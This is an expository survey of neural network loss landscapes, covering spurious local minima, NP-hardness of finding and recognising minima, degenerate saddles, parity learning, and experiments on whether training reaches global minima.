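Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie use three examples in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have label 0, and their midpoint (½, ½) has label 1. At the midpoint, a linear function, even with a constant term, takes the average of its values at the two ends. The best it can do is output ⅓ on all three examples, with a loss of ½(1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) = ⅓. Two ReLUs and an output bias fit the data exactly:

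1 − 2·max(0, x₁ − ½) − 2·max(0, ½ − x₁).

The same network has a spurious local minimum with no dead neurons. At this minimum, both ReLUs are active on all three examples and the output is ⅓ each time. After any small change to the weights, both ReLUs are still active, so the output is still linear in x on these examples and the loss cannot fall below ⅓.

Yun and colleagues prove that the training loss has local minima that are not globally optimal on every dataset that a linear function cannot fit exactly. Their proof assumes that the inputs are distinct and that the network has one output and a single hidden layer with at least two neurons. The activation only needs different slopes for positive and negative inputs, and the slopes can be as close as 1.001 and 1. Most real datasets meet the conditions on the data, but a linear function can usually fit a dataset exactly when it has more input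 features than examples.

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training*, extend the result to any depth, almost any differentiable loss, and every continuous activation that has a straight segment and is not a polynomial. As in the example, the best linear fit is easily shown to give a local minimum, but proving that the network can always fit the data better is harder. Earlier proofs constructed better weights by hand for particular activations. Christof and Kowalczyk instead use the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function.

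In a network with one hidden layer, a single neuron can produce the best linear fit, which leaves a second neuron free. Sums of many neurons' outputs can approximate any change in the network's output, including one that lowers the loss to first order. To first order, the effect of a sum on the loss is the sum of the individual effects, so at least one of those neurons must lower the loss by itself. The second neuron can use that neuron's incoming weights, and adding a small positive or negative multiple of its output then lowers the loss.

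These minima are not isolated. In a network with m weights and d inputs, they include a set of dimension at least m − d − 1, because the best linear fit fixes only d + 1 numbers. With ten inputs and a million weights, the set has at least 999,989 dimensions.

### Smooth activations at any width

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has no straight segment, but the same three examples still produce a spurious minimum. Yun and colleagues prove this for two hidden neurons and many activations, including the sigmoid and tanh. For the sigmoid, a simple argument works with any number of hidden neurons. It uses a network in which every hidden neuron has incoming weights (−1, −1), so that it receives −1 on all three examples, and the output weights are positive and make the output ⅓.

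The sigmoid curves upwards wherever its input is negative. Near this setting, the network's output is therefore convex along the line through the three inputs, so its value at the midpoint cannot exceed the average of its values at the ends. Fitting the labels would require a midpoint value above that average. The lowest possible loss near this setting is therefore again ⅓, which makes the setting a local minimum. It is spurious because three or more sigmoid neurons can fit the data exactly.

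This contradicts the 1995 theorem that sigmoid networks with as many hidden neurons as examples have no spurious minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) refuted that theorem with a much more general construction. It covers networks of any depth and width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation only has to be smooth and curved in some tiny region, with a nonzero value and slope there. For almost any inputs, some choice of labels gives the loss a spurious local minimum.

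For a network with d inputs, the construction needs more than d²/2 + 3d/2 examples. That threshold is 65 for ten inputs and 308,504 for images of 28 by 28 pixels, about five times the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits. The labels must also match the inputs so exactly that random labels would almost never qualify. Ding and colleagues remove the restriction on labels for sigmoid networks with one input and one hidden layer of any width, trained on more than five examples. In that case, a set of labels with positive volume works.

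Ding and colleagues originally conjectured the opposite. They proved for many activations that a wide enough network has no spurious minima with one training example, and then with two under stricter conditions. Their proof failed for three examples, which led them to the counterexample.

### Why the theorems for wide networks still hold

The theorems for wide networks rule out bad valleys or basins, but they allow flat spurious minima from which a path leads to lower loss without going uphill. In the sigmoid example, we can follow such a path by first moving output weight from one neuron to another while the loss stays at ⅓. Once a neuron's output weight is negative, its contribution curves downwards instead of upwards, and changing its incoming weights can create the hump needed to fit the labels.

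Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, call a connected set of local minima non-attracting if paths like this start arbitrarily close to it. They prove that such sets exist in deep sigmoid networks even when a layer has more neurons than there are examples. This disproves Nguyen and Hein's conjecture that every local minimum in these networks is global. But they also prove that, for squared error, if the layers after the wide one never widen, every spurious minimum in such a network belongs to a non-attracting set and so cannot be strict.

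Gradient descent can still stop in a non-attracting set, but Petzka and Sminchisescu expect the noise in stochastic gradient descent to move the weights out eventually. They conclude that one cannot prove from the shape of the loss alone that gradient descent always reaches a global minimum. A proof must also use the starting point, the noise or some property of the data.

Whether training reaches these minima depends heavily on where it starts. At the sigmoid minimum, all the hidden neurons have the same incoming weights, which a random start produces with probability zero. For ReLUs, the corresponding region has positive volume at any width, since it contains all weights for which every neuron is active on every example. A ReLU with standard normal weights and bias is active on all three examples above with probability ⅓, so ten such ReLUs all start that way about once in 59,000 tries.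 Training could still move the weights into such a region, but the convergence theorems for very wide networks rule this out by showing that the weights stay close to their random start.

### Minima that gradient descent does reach

Gradient descent often gets stuck in other spurious minima. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) train a "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. The teacher is a sum of k ReLUs whose weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The student is a sum of n ReLUs, and all output weights are fixed at 1. The inputs are random normal vectors, and the loss is half the expected squared difference between the two outputs. When n = k, the student can match the teacher exactly, so the global minimum is 0.

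Safran and Shamir prove that spurious minima exist for every n = k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent to a point where the gradient was almost zero, then used exact computer arithmetic to bound the derivatives there. The bounds show that the loss is higher everywhere on a tiny sphere around the point than at the point itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. For k = 6, the sphere's radius is about one ten-millionth and the loss at the minimum is at least 0.025.

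In 1,000 runs from random starts at each network size k, gradient descent ended near a spurious minimum 0.3% of the time at k = 6, 34.6% at k = 10, 80.3% at k = 15 and 94% at k = 20. These minima are strict, so no flat direction leads out of them. They don't contradict the theorems for wide networks, because the loss averages over infinitely many inputs and no finite network can be that wide.

A spurious minimum can still fit well. At k = 20, the average loss at these minima was 0.033, whereas a student that always predicted the teacher's average output would have a loss of about 3.4.

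At the minimum for k = 6, five student neurons each point mostly along a different teacher neuron, while the sixth points partly away from the remaining one. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, find that the number of these wrong-way neurons determines the loss. The other neurons offset the error that a wrong-way neuron causes, which removes the gradient that would otherwise turn it around. Training therefore ends at one of several separate loss levels.

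Huang and colleagues predict these levels by tracking the dot products among the student's neurons and between the student's neurons and the teacher's, since the loss depends on the student's weights only through these dot products. They derive exact equations for how training changes the dot products, then assume that all wrong-way neurons are alike and that all the others are alike. This leaves eleven equations when student and teacher have equal width. The numerical solutions match the levels that simulated training reached, but this doesn't prove that no other minima exist.

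With 17 teacher neurons and 10,000 random starts, the runs ended as follows:

| Wrong-way neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Some of the remaining runs ended with more than four wrong-way neurons, and others did not settle. The success rates are less certain than their decimal places imply. In other counts by Huang and colleagues, 57.5% and 64.2% of runs with 18 student neurons reached the global minimum, and in one count only 77.5% of runs with 19 did. Fixing the output weights does not cause the traps, since training them as well gave 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48%. Stochastic gradient descent follows the same course if it uses small enough steps and fresh examples at each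 step.

One extra neuron removes the minima with a single wrong-way neuron, but those with two or more can persist. In the minima that remain, the extra neuron takes part in the compensation, so they are not just the old minima with an idle neuron added. One extra neuron also helps less as the teacher grows. The share of runs that reached the global minimum fell from 99.7% with eight teacher neurons to 44% with nineteen.

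Safran and Shamir tested networks with up to 20 student neurons and found no spurious minima when the student had two extra neurons. In a larger set of runs by Huang and colleagues, a few networks with two extra neurons still ended in a spurious minimum. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two neurons turns several symmetric families of these minima into saddles.

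### When extra neurons fail and a skip connection helps

For some teachers, no number of extra neurons removes all the spurious minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, construct a teacher with two inputs and three ReLUs, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. The student's output weights are now trainable too. The expected loss on normally distributed inputs has a spurious local minimum at every student width of three or more.

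With three student neurons, this minimum is strict apart from the freedom to rescale each neuron's weights. For wider students, Zimmermann and colleagues split one neuron into several that point the same way and share its output weight. The wider network computes the same function and is still at a local minimum, but a flat one. They prove that this split does not create a path along which the loss decreases, although splitting a neuron often does.

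A skip connection can remove such minima. Here it means a direct path that adds a learned linear function of the input to the network's output. The reason it helps is that a ReLU is half an absolute value plus half a linear function:

max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z.

On normal inputs these two parts are uncorrelated, so the loss without a skip connection splits into two terms. Write s_i and w_i for the student's output weights and directions, and t_k and v_k for the teacher's. Then

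loss = (loss with ½|z| in place of each ReLU) + ⅛‖Σ s_i w_i − Σ t_k v_k‖².

The skip connection can cancel the second term whatever the neurons compute, leaving only the first to minimise. Without the skip connection, the same neurons have to reduce both terms, and a change that lowers one may raise the other.

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss if the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the teacher's directions lie in one plane. They conjecture that the directions need not lie in a plane. Generative AI did much of the work of finding the proofs, and the proof checker Lean has verified them.

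On a finite dataset, the theorem covers only local minima that have the lowest loss within a fixed distance, and it requires the inputs to be close enough to normally distributed. It also applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Skip connections in deep networks usually bypass a few layers at a time, and it is still unknown whether a learned linear skip improves a deep network's loss surface.

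## How can training be hard when there are no bad local minima?

Spurious minima can stop training before it reaches a global minimum, but training can be hard even without them. NP-hardness applies to every training method, whatever the loss surface looks like. If a family of losses is NP-hard to minimize and has no spurious minima, then finding any local minimum must be hard.

### What P ≠ NP implies about loss surfaces

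Suppose we can quickly turn each instance of an NP-hard problem into a loss whose lowest value reveals the answer. If P ≠ NP, some of these losses must have spurious local minima or local minima that are hard to find. Otherwise, some fast method would always find a local minimum, and that minimum would be global. We could then solve any instance quickly by building its loss, running the method and evaluating the loss at the result, so P would equal NP.

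The small ReLU networks whose training is NP-hard do have spurious minima. In the datasets for two ReLUs, for example, both neurons output zero on every example when every weight is −1. The loss is flat around that point, so it is a local minimum even when an exact fit exists. Deep linear networks with squared error have no spurious minima, but regression trains them quickly, so they don't encode a hard problem. Networks with as many hidden neurons as examples don't encode one either, because they can fit any labels.

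The argument needs some care about precision. A local minimum can have irrational coordinates, so a method may only be able to return a point near it. This is good enough if the lowest losses for "yes" and "no" instances are far enough apart. Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, give an example based on the problem of finding k mutual friends among m people. Each person i has a variable x_i, which is 1 if we choose them and −1 if we don't. A valid choice satisfies these equations:

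- x_i² = 1 for every person
- Σ x_i = 2k − m
- (x_i + 1)(x_j + 1) = 0 for every pair who are not friends

Let g(x) be a weighted sum of the squared errors in these equations. If k mutual friends exist, the lowest value of g is 0. Ahmadi and Hall prove that otherwise g is at least 1 everywhere, so any point with g below 1 shows that k mutual friends exist.

They also show how to remove the spurious minima without making the exact problem easy. Add one variable w and consider

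f(x, w) = e^w g(x).

The slope of f in the direction of w is f itself, so the gradient can be zero only where f is zero, and every critical point is a global minimum. If there are no k mutual friends, f has no critical points. A fast method that found a critical point whenever one existed would solve the friends problem and prove P = NP. Ahmadi and Hall show that finding a critical point is probably still hard even if we know that one exists, because a fast method would refute the planted clique conjecture, which concerns groups of friends hidden in random networks.

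But for any fixed x, f approaches zero as w goes to minus infinity. Gradient descent with small enough steps can make both f and its gradient as small as we like without finding any friends. In this example, getting close to the lowest value is easy even though finding an exact minimum is hard. Theorems about local minima do not cover this case, because the descent never reaches a minimum.

### What can be found quickly

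Gradient descent can quickly find points where the gradient is small, provided that the loss F has a lower bound and its gradient changes at a limited rate. If moving a distance d changes the gradient by at most Ld, a step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇F‖²/(2L). The gradient can therefore exceed ε for at most

2L(F_start − F_lowest)/ε²

steps. Each additional decimal place of accuracy multiplies this bound by 100, so the method is fast for moderate accuracy but not for thirty decimal places.

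Without limits like these, even rough approximation can be hard. Ahmadi and Hall study cubic polynomials in n variables, which can have no lower bound. At the origin, the gradient is at most √n times the largest coefficient. They prove that unless P = NP, no fast method is guaranteed to find a point that improves on this bound by a factor of n^η, for any fixed η > 0. This holds even when there is an exact critical point whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1.

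A small gradient might also mean that training is near a saddle. Near a strict saddle, gradient descent steps grow exponentially once the weights have moved slightly in a direction where the loss curves downwards. In 2017, Jin, Ge and colleagues proved that occasional small random perturbations are enough to start this growth. Their method finds a point with a small gradient and almost no downward curvature in as many steps, up to logarithmic factors, as gradient descent needs to find a small gradient alone.

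The function (x² − 1)² shows why optimization methods add randomness. It has minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum at 0. A rule that always moves downhill must step left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of 0. If its steps vary continuously with x, the step at 0 must be zero, so a run that starts at 0 stays there. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) uses this example.

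They also prove that avoiding strict saddles to high accuracy is PLS-complete, even for functions on a square. PLS is the class of search problems that a series of quick improvements can solve, although the series may be exponentially long. A fast method for this problem would give one for every problem in PLS, and nobody knows of such a method. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' result because the number of steps in their result grows with 1/ε, while the size of the problem here grows only with the number of digits in ε.

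### Minima that are hard to recognise

A point with zero gradient and no downward curvature may still be a degenerate saddle, such as the origin for the three-weight loss ½(abc − 1)². Even recognising a local minimum is NP-hard in general, as Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 for quadratic functions of non-negative variables.

The dormitory problem shows why. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, describe a construction that turns it into a polynomial without constraints. To find out whether r compatible students exist, give each student a variable x_i and let

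p(x) = (r − ½)(Σ x_i⁴ + 2 Σ x_i²x_j²) − (Σ x_i²)²,

where the second sum runs over the incompatible pairs. If r compatible students exist, setting their variables to t and the others to 0 gives p = −(r/2)t⁴, so the origin is not a local minimum. If they don't exist, p is positive everywhere except at the origin, which is then the global minimum.

With two students and r = 2, the polynomial for an incompatible pair is ½(x₁² + x₂²)², which rises in every direction. For a compatible pair it is

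½x₁⁴ + ½x₂⁴ − 2x₁²x₂².

This rises if we change either variable alone but falls if we change both equally. With 400 students and r = 100, there is a way down from the origin only if 100 of the students are all compatible with each other. The derivatives up to third order are all zero at the origin, so we can't use them to find the way down.

Ahmadi and Zhang prove that these polynomials have no local minimum when r compatible students exist. Every local minimum of these polynomials is therefore global, but deciding whether a given polynomial has one is NP-hard.

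Unless P = NP, a local minimum can be hard to find even when one definitely exists, as it does when the variables are confined to a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Pardalos and Vavasis asked in 1992 how hard this is for quadratic functions. Ahmadi and Zhang answer by replacing each x_i² in the polynomial with a non-negative variable y_i and limiting the sum of these variables to some large number B. If no r compatible students exist, the only local minimum is at the origin. Otherwise every local minimum lies on the far face, where the variables sum to B. Knowing roughly where one local minimum is would therefore solve the dormitory problem. They conclude that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always get within distance c^n of a local minimum, where n is the number of variables and c is any constant.

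Degenerate saddles are another obstacle. In 2016, Anandkumar and Ge gave a fast method for escaping saddles that can be detected from the first three derivatives, but proved that the task becomes NP-hard at fourth order. In the dormitory polynomial, for example, the fourth-order terms encode a puzzle, and they alone determine which directions lead down.

In the worst case, nobody can quickly certify that a finished training run has reached even a local minimum. Some cases are easy. If the gradient is zero and every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, the point is a local minimum, while a negative eigenvalue rules this out. With squared error, a loss of zero proves that the minimum is global. The difficult case is a positive loss with some zero eigenvalues and no negative ones. ReLU networks often have zero eigenvalues because rescaling an active neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can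 leave the output unchanged. However, the hard polynomials encode puzzles, so they don't show that the losses of ordinary networks are equally hard to check.

### Removing the bad minima with an extra neuron

Some theorems eliminate spurious minima by changing the loss. Liang, Sun and colleagues proved in 2018 that adding one special neuron and a penalty is enough for certain classification problems. In 2019, Kawaguchi and Kaelbling extended the result to regression and to classification with many classes. The added neuron computes an exponential, so the network's output becomes

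f(x) + c·exp(w·x + d),

and the loss gets an extra term λc². At a local minimum, the effect of the added neuron vanishes and the original weights are a global minimum of the original loss.

The proof is short if the loss on each example is convex and differentiable and the inputs are distinct. Let S be the sum of ℓ′_i·exp(w·x_i + d) over the examples, where ℓ′_i is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. Setting the slopes for c and d to zero gives

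S + 2λc = 0 and cS = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by c gives 2λc² = 0, so c must be zero. When c is zero, changing w does not affect the loss, so small changes to w give other local minima, where S must also be zero. Exponentials with different inputs x_i can cancel for all these values of w only if every ℓ′_i is zero. With squared error, the original network then fits every example exactly.

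The proof also shows why the theorem does not make training easier. If the original network cannot fit the data exactly, the modified loss has no local minima. If it can, any exact fit with c = 0 is a global minimum. For squared error, deciding whether the modified loss has a local minimum is therefore the same problem as deciding whether the original network can fit the data exactly, which is NP-hard for small ReLU networks.

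A network with two hidden ReLUs can fit the training examples (1, 1) and (2, −1), but if both neurons start dead, their gradients are zero and only the added neuron changes. Its outputs all have the same sign, so it can fit one label but not the other, and half the sum of the squared errors can never fall below ½. Since the modified loss has no local minimum here, training either stops at a saddle or sends the added neuron's weights to infinity. The modification removes the flat minimum but leaves the original neurons dead.

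Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019) discuss this problem in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* and point out that it can affect other landscape theorems. Even the linear network with loss (abc − 1)² has a decreasing path to infinity. At

a = −1/k, b = √k, c = 1/k

the loss is (1 + k^(−3/2))², which falls towards 1 as k grows, although the global minimum is 0. Gradient descent with very small steps cannot follow this path, however, because it keeps a² − b² constant, while along the path this difference goes to minus infinity. A decreasing path to infinity is therefore a gap in the proof of convergence, and a particular method may or may not fall into it.

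For some classifiers, Liang and colleagues stop the weights from growing without bound while the loss falls. They penalise the cubes of the weights' sizes, so the loss goes to infinity whenever the weights do. Their simplest result covers networks with one hidden layer of at least n + 1 neurons, activation max(0, z)², and n distinct training examples. For almost all sufficiently small penalties, the network classifies every training example correctly at every local minimum. The theorem doesn't bound how long training takes to reach a local minimum.

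### Tree tensor networks

Linear networks have benign loss landscapes but cannot represent hard functions. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which can represent hard functions and still have mostly benign landscapes.

In a tree tensor network, each node combines the vectors from its children into one vector and passes it to its parent. The combination is linear in each incoming vector when the others stay fixed. For example, xy is linear in x when y is fixed, and in y when x is fixed, but not in the two together. The coefficients of these combinations are the trainable weights. If every node has only one child, the model is a deep linear network.

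Nodes with several children can act as logic gates. The vector (1, 0) represents 0, and (0, 1) represents 1. An AND node maps the pair (0, 1), (0, 1) to (0, 1) and the other three pairs to (1, 0). Other gates work in the same way. A tree can therefore quickly evaluate any logic formula in which each variable appears only once, such as (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄).

Furman and colleagues consider the average squared error over all possible inputs, for any target that the tree can represent exactly. They prove that every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point is global. A minimum-norm point is one where no other weights computing the same function have a smaller sum of squares. In the network with output abx, for example, a = b = 1 is a minimum-norm point, while a = 2 and b = ½ compute the same function with a larger sum of squares.

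**How the proof lowers the loss.** At a minimum-norm critical point that is not global, some connections use fewer dimensions than are available. The proof takes a connected group of N nodes joined by such connections and chooses an unused direction on each connection. It then changes all N nodes at once by an amount proportional to t, so that they send and receive signals along these directions. Changing only some of the nodes has no effect, because an unchanged neighbour does not respond to the new signal. Changing all of them adds t^N·U to the output, where U can be chosen to point towards the target. For small t, the loss therefore falls by an amount proportional to t^N. In the three-weight chain at the origin, N is 3 and the loss falls by about t³.

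The minimum-norm condition is necessary. Furman and colleagues construct a tree with three leaves whose target is x₀y₀z₀ + x₁y₁z₁ + x₂y₂z₂. At one spurious local minimum, the tree computes only the first two terms. Six extra weights at the root don't affect the output there, but they interfere with learning the third term. A change of size m can reduce the error on that term by about m³, but it adds errors of about m² elsewhere. Removing the six weights lowers the sum of squared weights from 14 to 8 without changing the output. More generally, there is always a path to lower loss that never goes uphill, so the landscape has no bad valleys.

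With very small steps, gradient descent that starts at a minimum-norm point passes only through such points. An ordinary random start isn't exactly minimum-norm. Weight decay drives the weights towards minimum-norm points, but it also adds a penalty to the loss, and the theorem applies only to the loss without that penalty. The three-weight chain is a tree tensor network, and any positive weight decay turns its saddle at the origin into a local minimum. The paper's summary that regularised solutions have no spurious minima is therefore too broad.

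The other conditions matter too, because spurious minima can appear if the tree cannot represent the target, the connections form a ring, or the loss is not squared error. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem about minimum-norm minima. It has also verified a second theorem, which states that some connection uses fewer dimensions than it has at every critical point that isn't a global minimum. Language models wrote the formal proofs, and this work exposed a gap in the case where the target is zero, which Furman and colleagues then fixed.

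### Why gradient methods cannot learn parity

A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among some chosen input bits is odd or even. Tree tensor networks can represent every parity, and so can ReLU networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of bits. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that no efficient method can learn an unknown parity from statistical queries. A statistical query returns the average of some bounded function of an input and its label, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the average loss uses information of this kind, because each component of the gradient is an average over the examples.

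The proof relies on the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. Write the label as 1 for even and −1 for odd, and let χ_A be the parity of the bits in a set A. Averaged over all inputs, χ_A·χ_B is zero whenever A and B differ. For any function h with values between −1 and 1, let h_A be the average of h·χ_A. Since the parities are perpendicular to one another,

Σ h_A² ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets of input bits. At most 1/τ² of these averages can therefore be larger than τ in magnitude. For all the other sets, zero is an acceptable answer to the query, so the answer does not help to tell them apart.

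For squared error, the gradient depends on the target parity χ_A only through the average of χ_A times the slopes of the network's output. At any given weights, these averages are tiny for almost every set A, so the gradient is nearly the same for almost every target parity. With 100 bits and a tolerance of one millionth, each query can rule out at most 10^12 of about 10^30 sets, so some parities require about 10^18 queries. If we know the parity involves only three of the 100 bits, there are 161,700 candidates, and the argument no longer rules out fast learning.

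Stochastic gradient descent can use individual examples, so Kearns's theorem does not cover it directly. Furman and colleagues cite work by Abbe and others that extends the result to stochastic gradient descent with limited precision and large enough batches.

This is a different kind of hardness from NP-hardness. Parity is hard for gradient methods, but Gaussian elimination can learn it in polynomial time because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown set. Kearns's theorem also doesn't assume P ≠ NP.

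### A saddle that gets flatter with every input

Since minimum-norm minima are not the obstacle, Furman and colleagues look for the difficulty in degenerate saddles. They study the parity of all n bits on a balanced binary tree, where n is a power of two and at least 4. Each of its n/2 leaves reads two bits. If every weight is ½, the network gives even and odd equal scores on every input. This point is a critical point, and they prove that near it

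L(θ) − L(θ₀) ≥ −C‖θ − θ₀‖^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C, where L is the average loss, θ₀ is the critical point and θ is any setting of the weights close to it. In their terminology, the saddle has order at least n/2.

This is because parity depends on every bit. As long as a leaf keeps its original weights, the output doesn't depend on that leaf's two input bits, and any function that doesn't depend on every bit is uncorrelated with the full parity. The root must change as well, because its original weights give even and odd the same score. So the network can start to improve only when the n/2 leaves and the root all change together. With 100 inputs, the exponent in the bound would be 51, so halving the distance from the saddle would divide the greatest possible improvement by more than 2 × 10^15. (The number of inputs to a balanced tree must be a power of two, but the arithmetic is similar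 for 128.) Furman and colleagues suspect that the true order is n − 2, which they have checked numerically for 4 and 8 inputs.

Flatness of this kind affects how long gradient descent takes to leave the saddle. If the loss falls like s^k along some direction, where s is the distance from the saddle, the speed of gradient descent is proportional to s^(k−1). Starting ten times closer adds a fixed amount of time at a strict saddle, where k is 2, but multiplies the time by about 10^(k−2) when k is larger. In the three-weight chain, where k is 3, gradient descent with step size 0.01 takes about 100,000 steps if all weights start at one thousandth, and about 100 million if they start at one millionth.

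The link between these saddles and the hardness of parity remains a hypothesis. The bound applies to one saddle for one target, and nobody has proved that gradient descent passes near that saddle from a typical starting point. Kearns's theorem guarantees only that any given gradient method fails on some parities, which need not include the parity of all the bits. Random noise might also help gradient descent escape the saddle sooner than its flatness suggests.

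The landscape theorem applies only to the population loss, the average over every possible input (about 10^30 inputs for 100 bits). Stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples follows the gradient of this loss with added noise, but training repeatedly on a fixed dataset minimises a different function. Tree tensor networks also lack standard activation functions, and each input enters the tree only once. Furman and colleagues note that networks with a bilinear activation are equivalent to tree tensor networks that can copy their inputs, but they leave the extension to copying for future work.

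## What do real training runs reach, and do the theorems apply to them?

Experiments show how low the training loss gets, but only sometimes how close it is to the global minimum. The usual losses cannot go below zero, so a run that ends near zero has come close to the lowest possible loss. If a run ends well above zero, it may have got stuck, or the network may be unable to fit the data any better. Much of the evidence that training works comes from image classifiers whose loss ended near zero, whereas large language models end well above zero.

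### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A small version of the Inception network matched all the training labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons matched 99.34% of the training labels. Training used the same settings as for the true labels and took only a small constant factor longer.

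Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorised them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks limited to simple rules would have had a high training error on such data.

The theorems about wide networks do not explain this success, because they typically require about one hidden neuron per training example, and 512 neurons are about a hundred times too few. The network has about 24 weights for each image, which is evidently enough for gradient descent to succeed. The experiment also does not contradict the NP-hardness of training, which is a worst-case result.

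Some runs, however, did not fit all the random labels. AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, matched 99.82% of them without weight decay but failed to converge with it. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues thought that better settings might bring this to 100%, but we can't tell from this run whether the network could have matched the remaining 5%.

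### Why larger networks end at similar losses

Researchers in the 2010s noticed that large networks trained from different random starts ended with similar losses. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues tested this in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), using MNIST images of handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons, then rescaled the losses so that the averages for different sizes were roughly equal. The losses clustered more tightly as the networks got larger.

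The clustering is weak evidence about the global minimum, because runs would also end at similar losses if they all stopped equally far above it. The plotted losses were also for test images, and the correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500.

To explain the clustering, Choromanska and colleagues compared the training loss to the energy of a spin glass, a model of a magnet whose parts pull on one another in random ways. The energy is

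L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} … w_{i_H}, with Σ w_i² = Λ.

Here H is the number of layers of weights, Λ is the number of distinct weights in a simplified network, and the coefficients X are independent, normally distributed random numbers. The first sum runs over every ordered choice of H weights.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had already worked out where the critical points of this function lie. When Λ is large, almost every critical point higher than

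−2Λ√((H−1)/H)

is a saddle with many downward directions, so local minima lie in a narrow band between this height and the global minimum. For three layers of weights, the band runs from about −1.633Λ down to −1.657Λ. The average height of the surface is zero, so even the worst local minimum in the band is more than 98% as deep as the best.

This theory predicts a vast number of local minima slightly worse than the global minimum, so it does not imply that every local minimum is global. The barriers between these minima grow in proportion to Λ, and Choromanska and colleagues conclude that finding the global minimum would take exponentially long. They don't regard this as a practical problem, because they expect the global minimum to overfit, doing well on the training data but worse on new data.

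Turning a ReLU network into a spin glass requires strong assumptions. Like Kawaguchi's later work, the derivation writes the network's output as a sum over paths and assumes that each path is on with the same probability regardless of the input. It also treats the inputs to different paths as independent. In a network with 100 pixels and 500 hidden neurons, each pixel starts 500 paths, so the model replaces the pixel with 500 unrelated random numbers. For the absolute error, it assumes that the label is either the largest output the network can produce or its negative, which makes the loss linear in the output.

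Later researchers mostly treated the comparison as an analogy. In *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, Milne objected that the pixels of real images are strongly correlated, not independent. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the calculation beyond ReLUs but called the original assumptions very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer derives explicit links to neural networks and instead uses spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent in many dimensions.

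### Bad minima that training reaches from unusual starts

In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) show that the starting point matters when training large networks, which suggests that these networks have bad minima. They first trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, reaching a loss of 1.57, then set the weights of a deep ReLU network to copy it, with biases large enough to keep every neuron active on every training image. Small changes to the weights then leave the network linear on the training data, as in the three-example network stuck at its best linear fit.

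They trained the network from this start and from several others:

| Starting weights | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Default random start | 4.60 | 0.006 |
| Copy of the linear classifier | 1.570 | 1.570 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 |
| Random biases between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 |
| Random biases between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 |

A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so two of these runs ended no better than guessing. In the last row, training got stuck only after Goldblum and colleagues turned off momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

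The final gradients were small but not exactly zero, so these runs do not strictly prove that the end points are local minima. But the Hessians had no clearly negative eigenvalues, and in the default run the same network reached a loss more than 200 times lower than the copied classifier's.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that ordinary training avoids bad minima because researchers have refined starting weights and optimisers over many years. This also means that published successes are a biased sample, since people rarely keep using an architecture or setting that trains badly.

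When training starts from ordinary initial weights, the loss surface along the way looks fairly simple. Sun and colleagues describe experiments in which the loss falls almost steadily along the straight line from the random initial weights to the trained ones, with an occasional small bump near the start. Milne found that during training on three image datasets, the loss almost always curves upwards in the direction of the gradient, as a convex function would.

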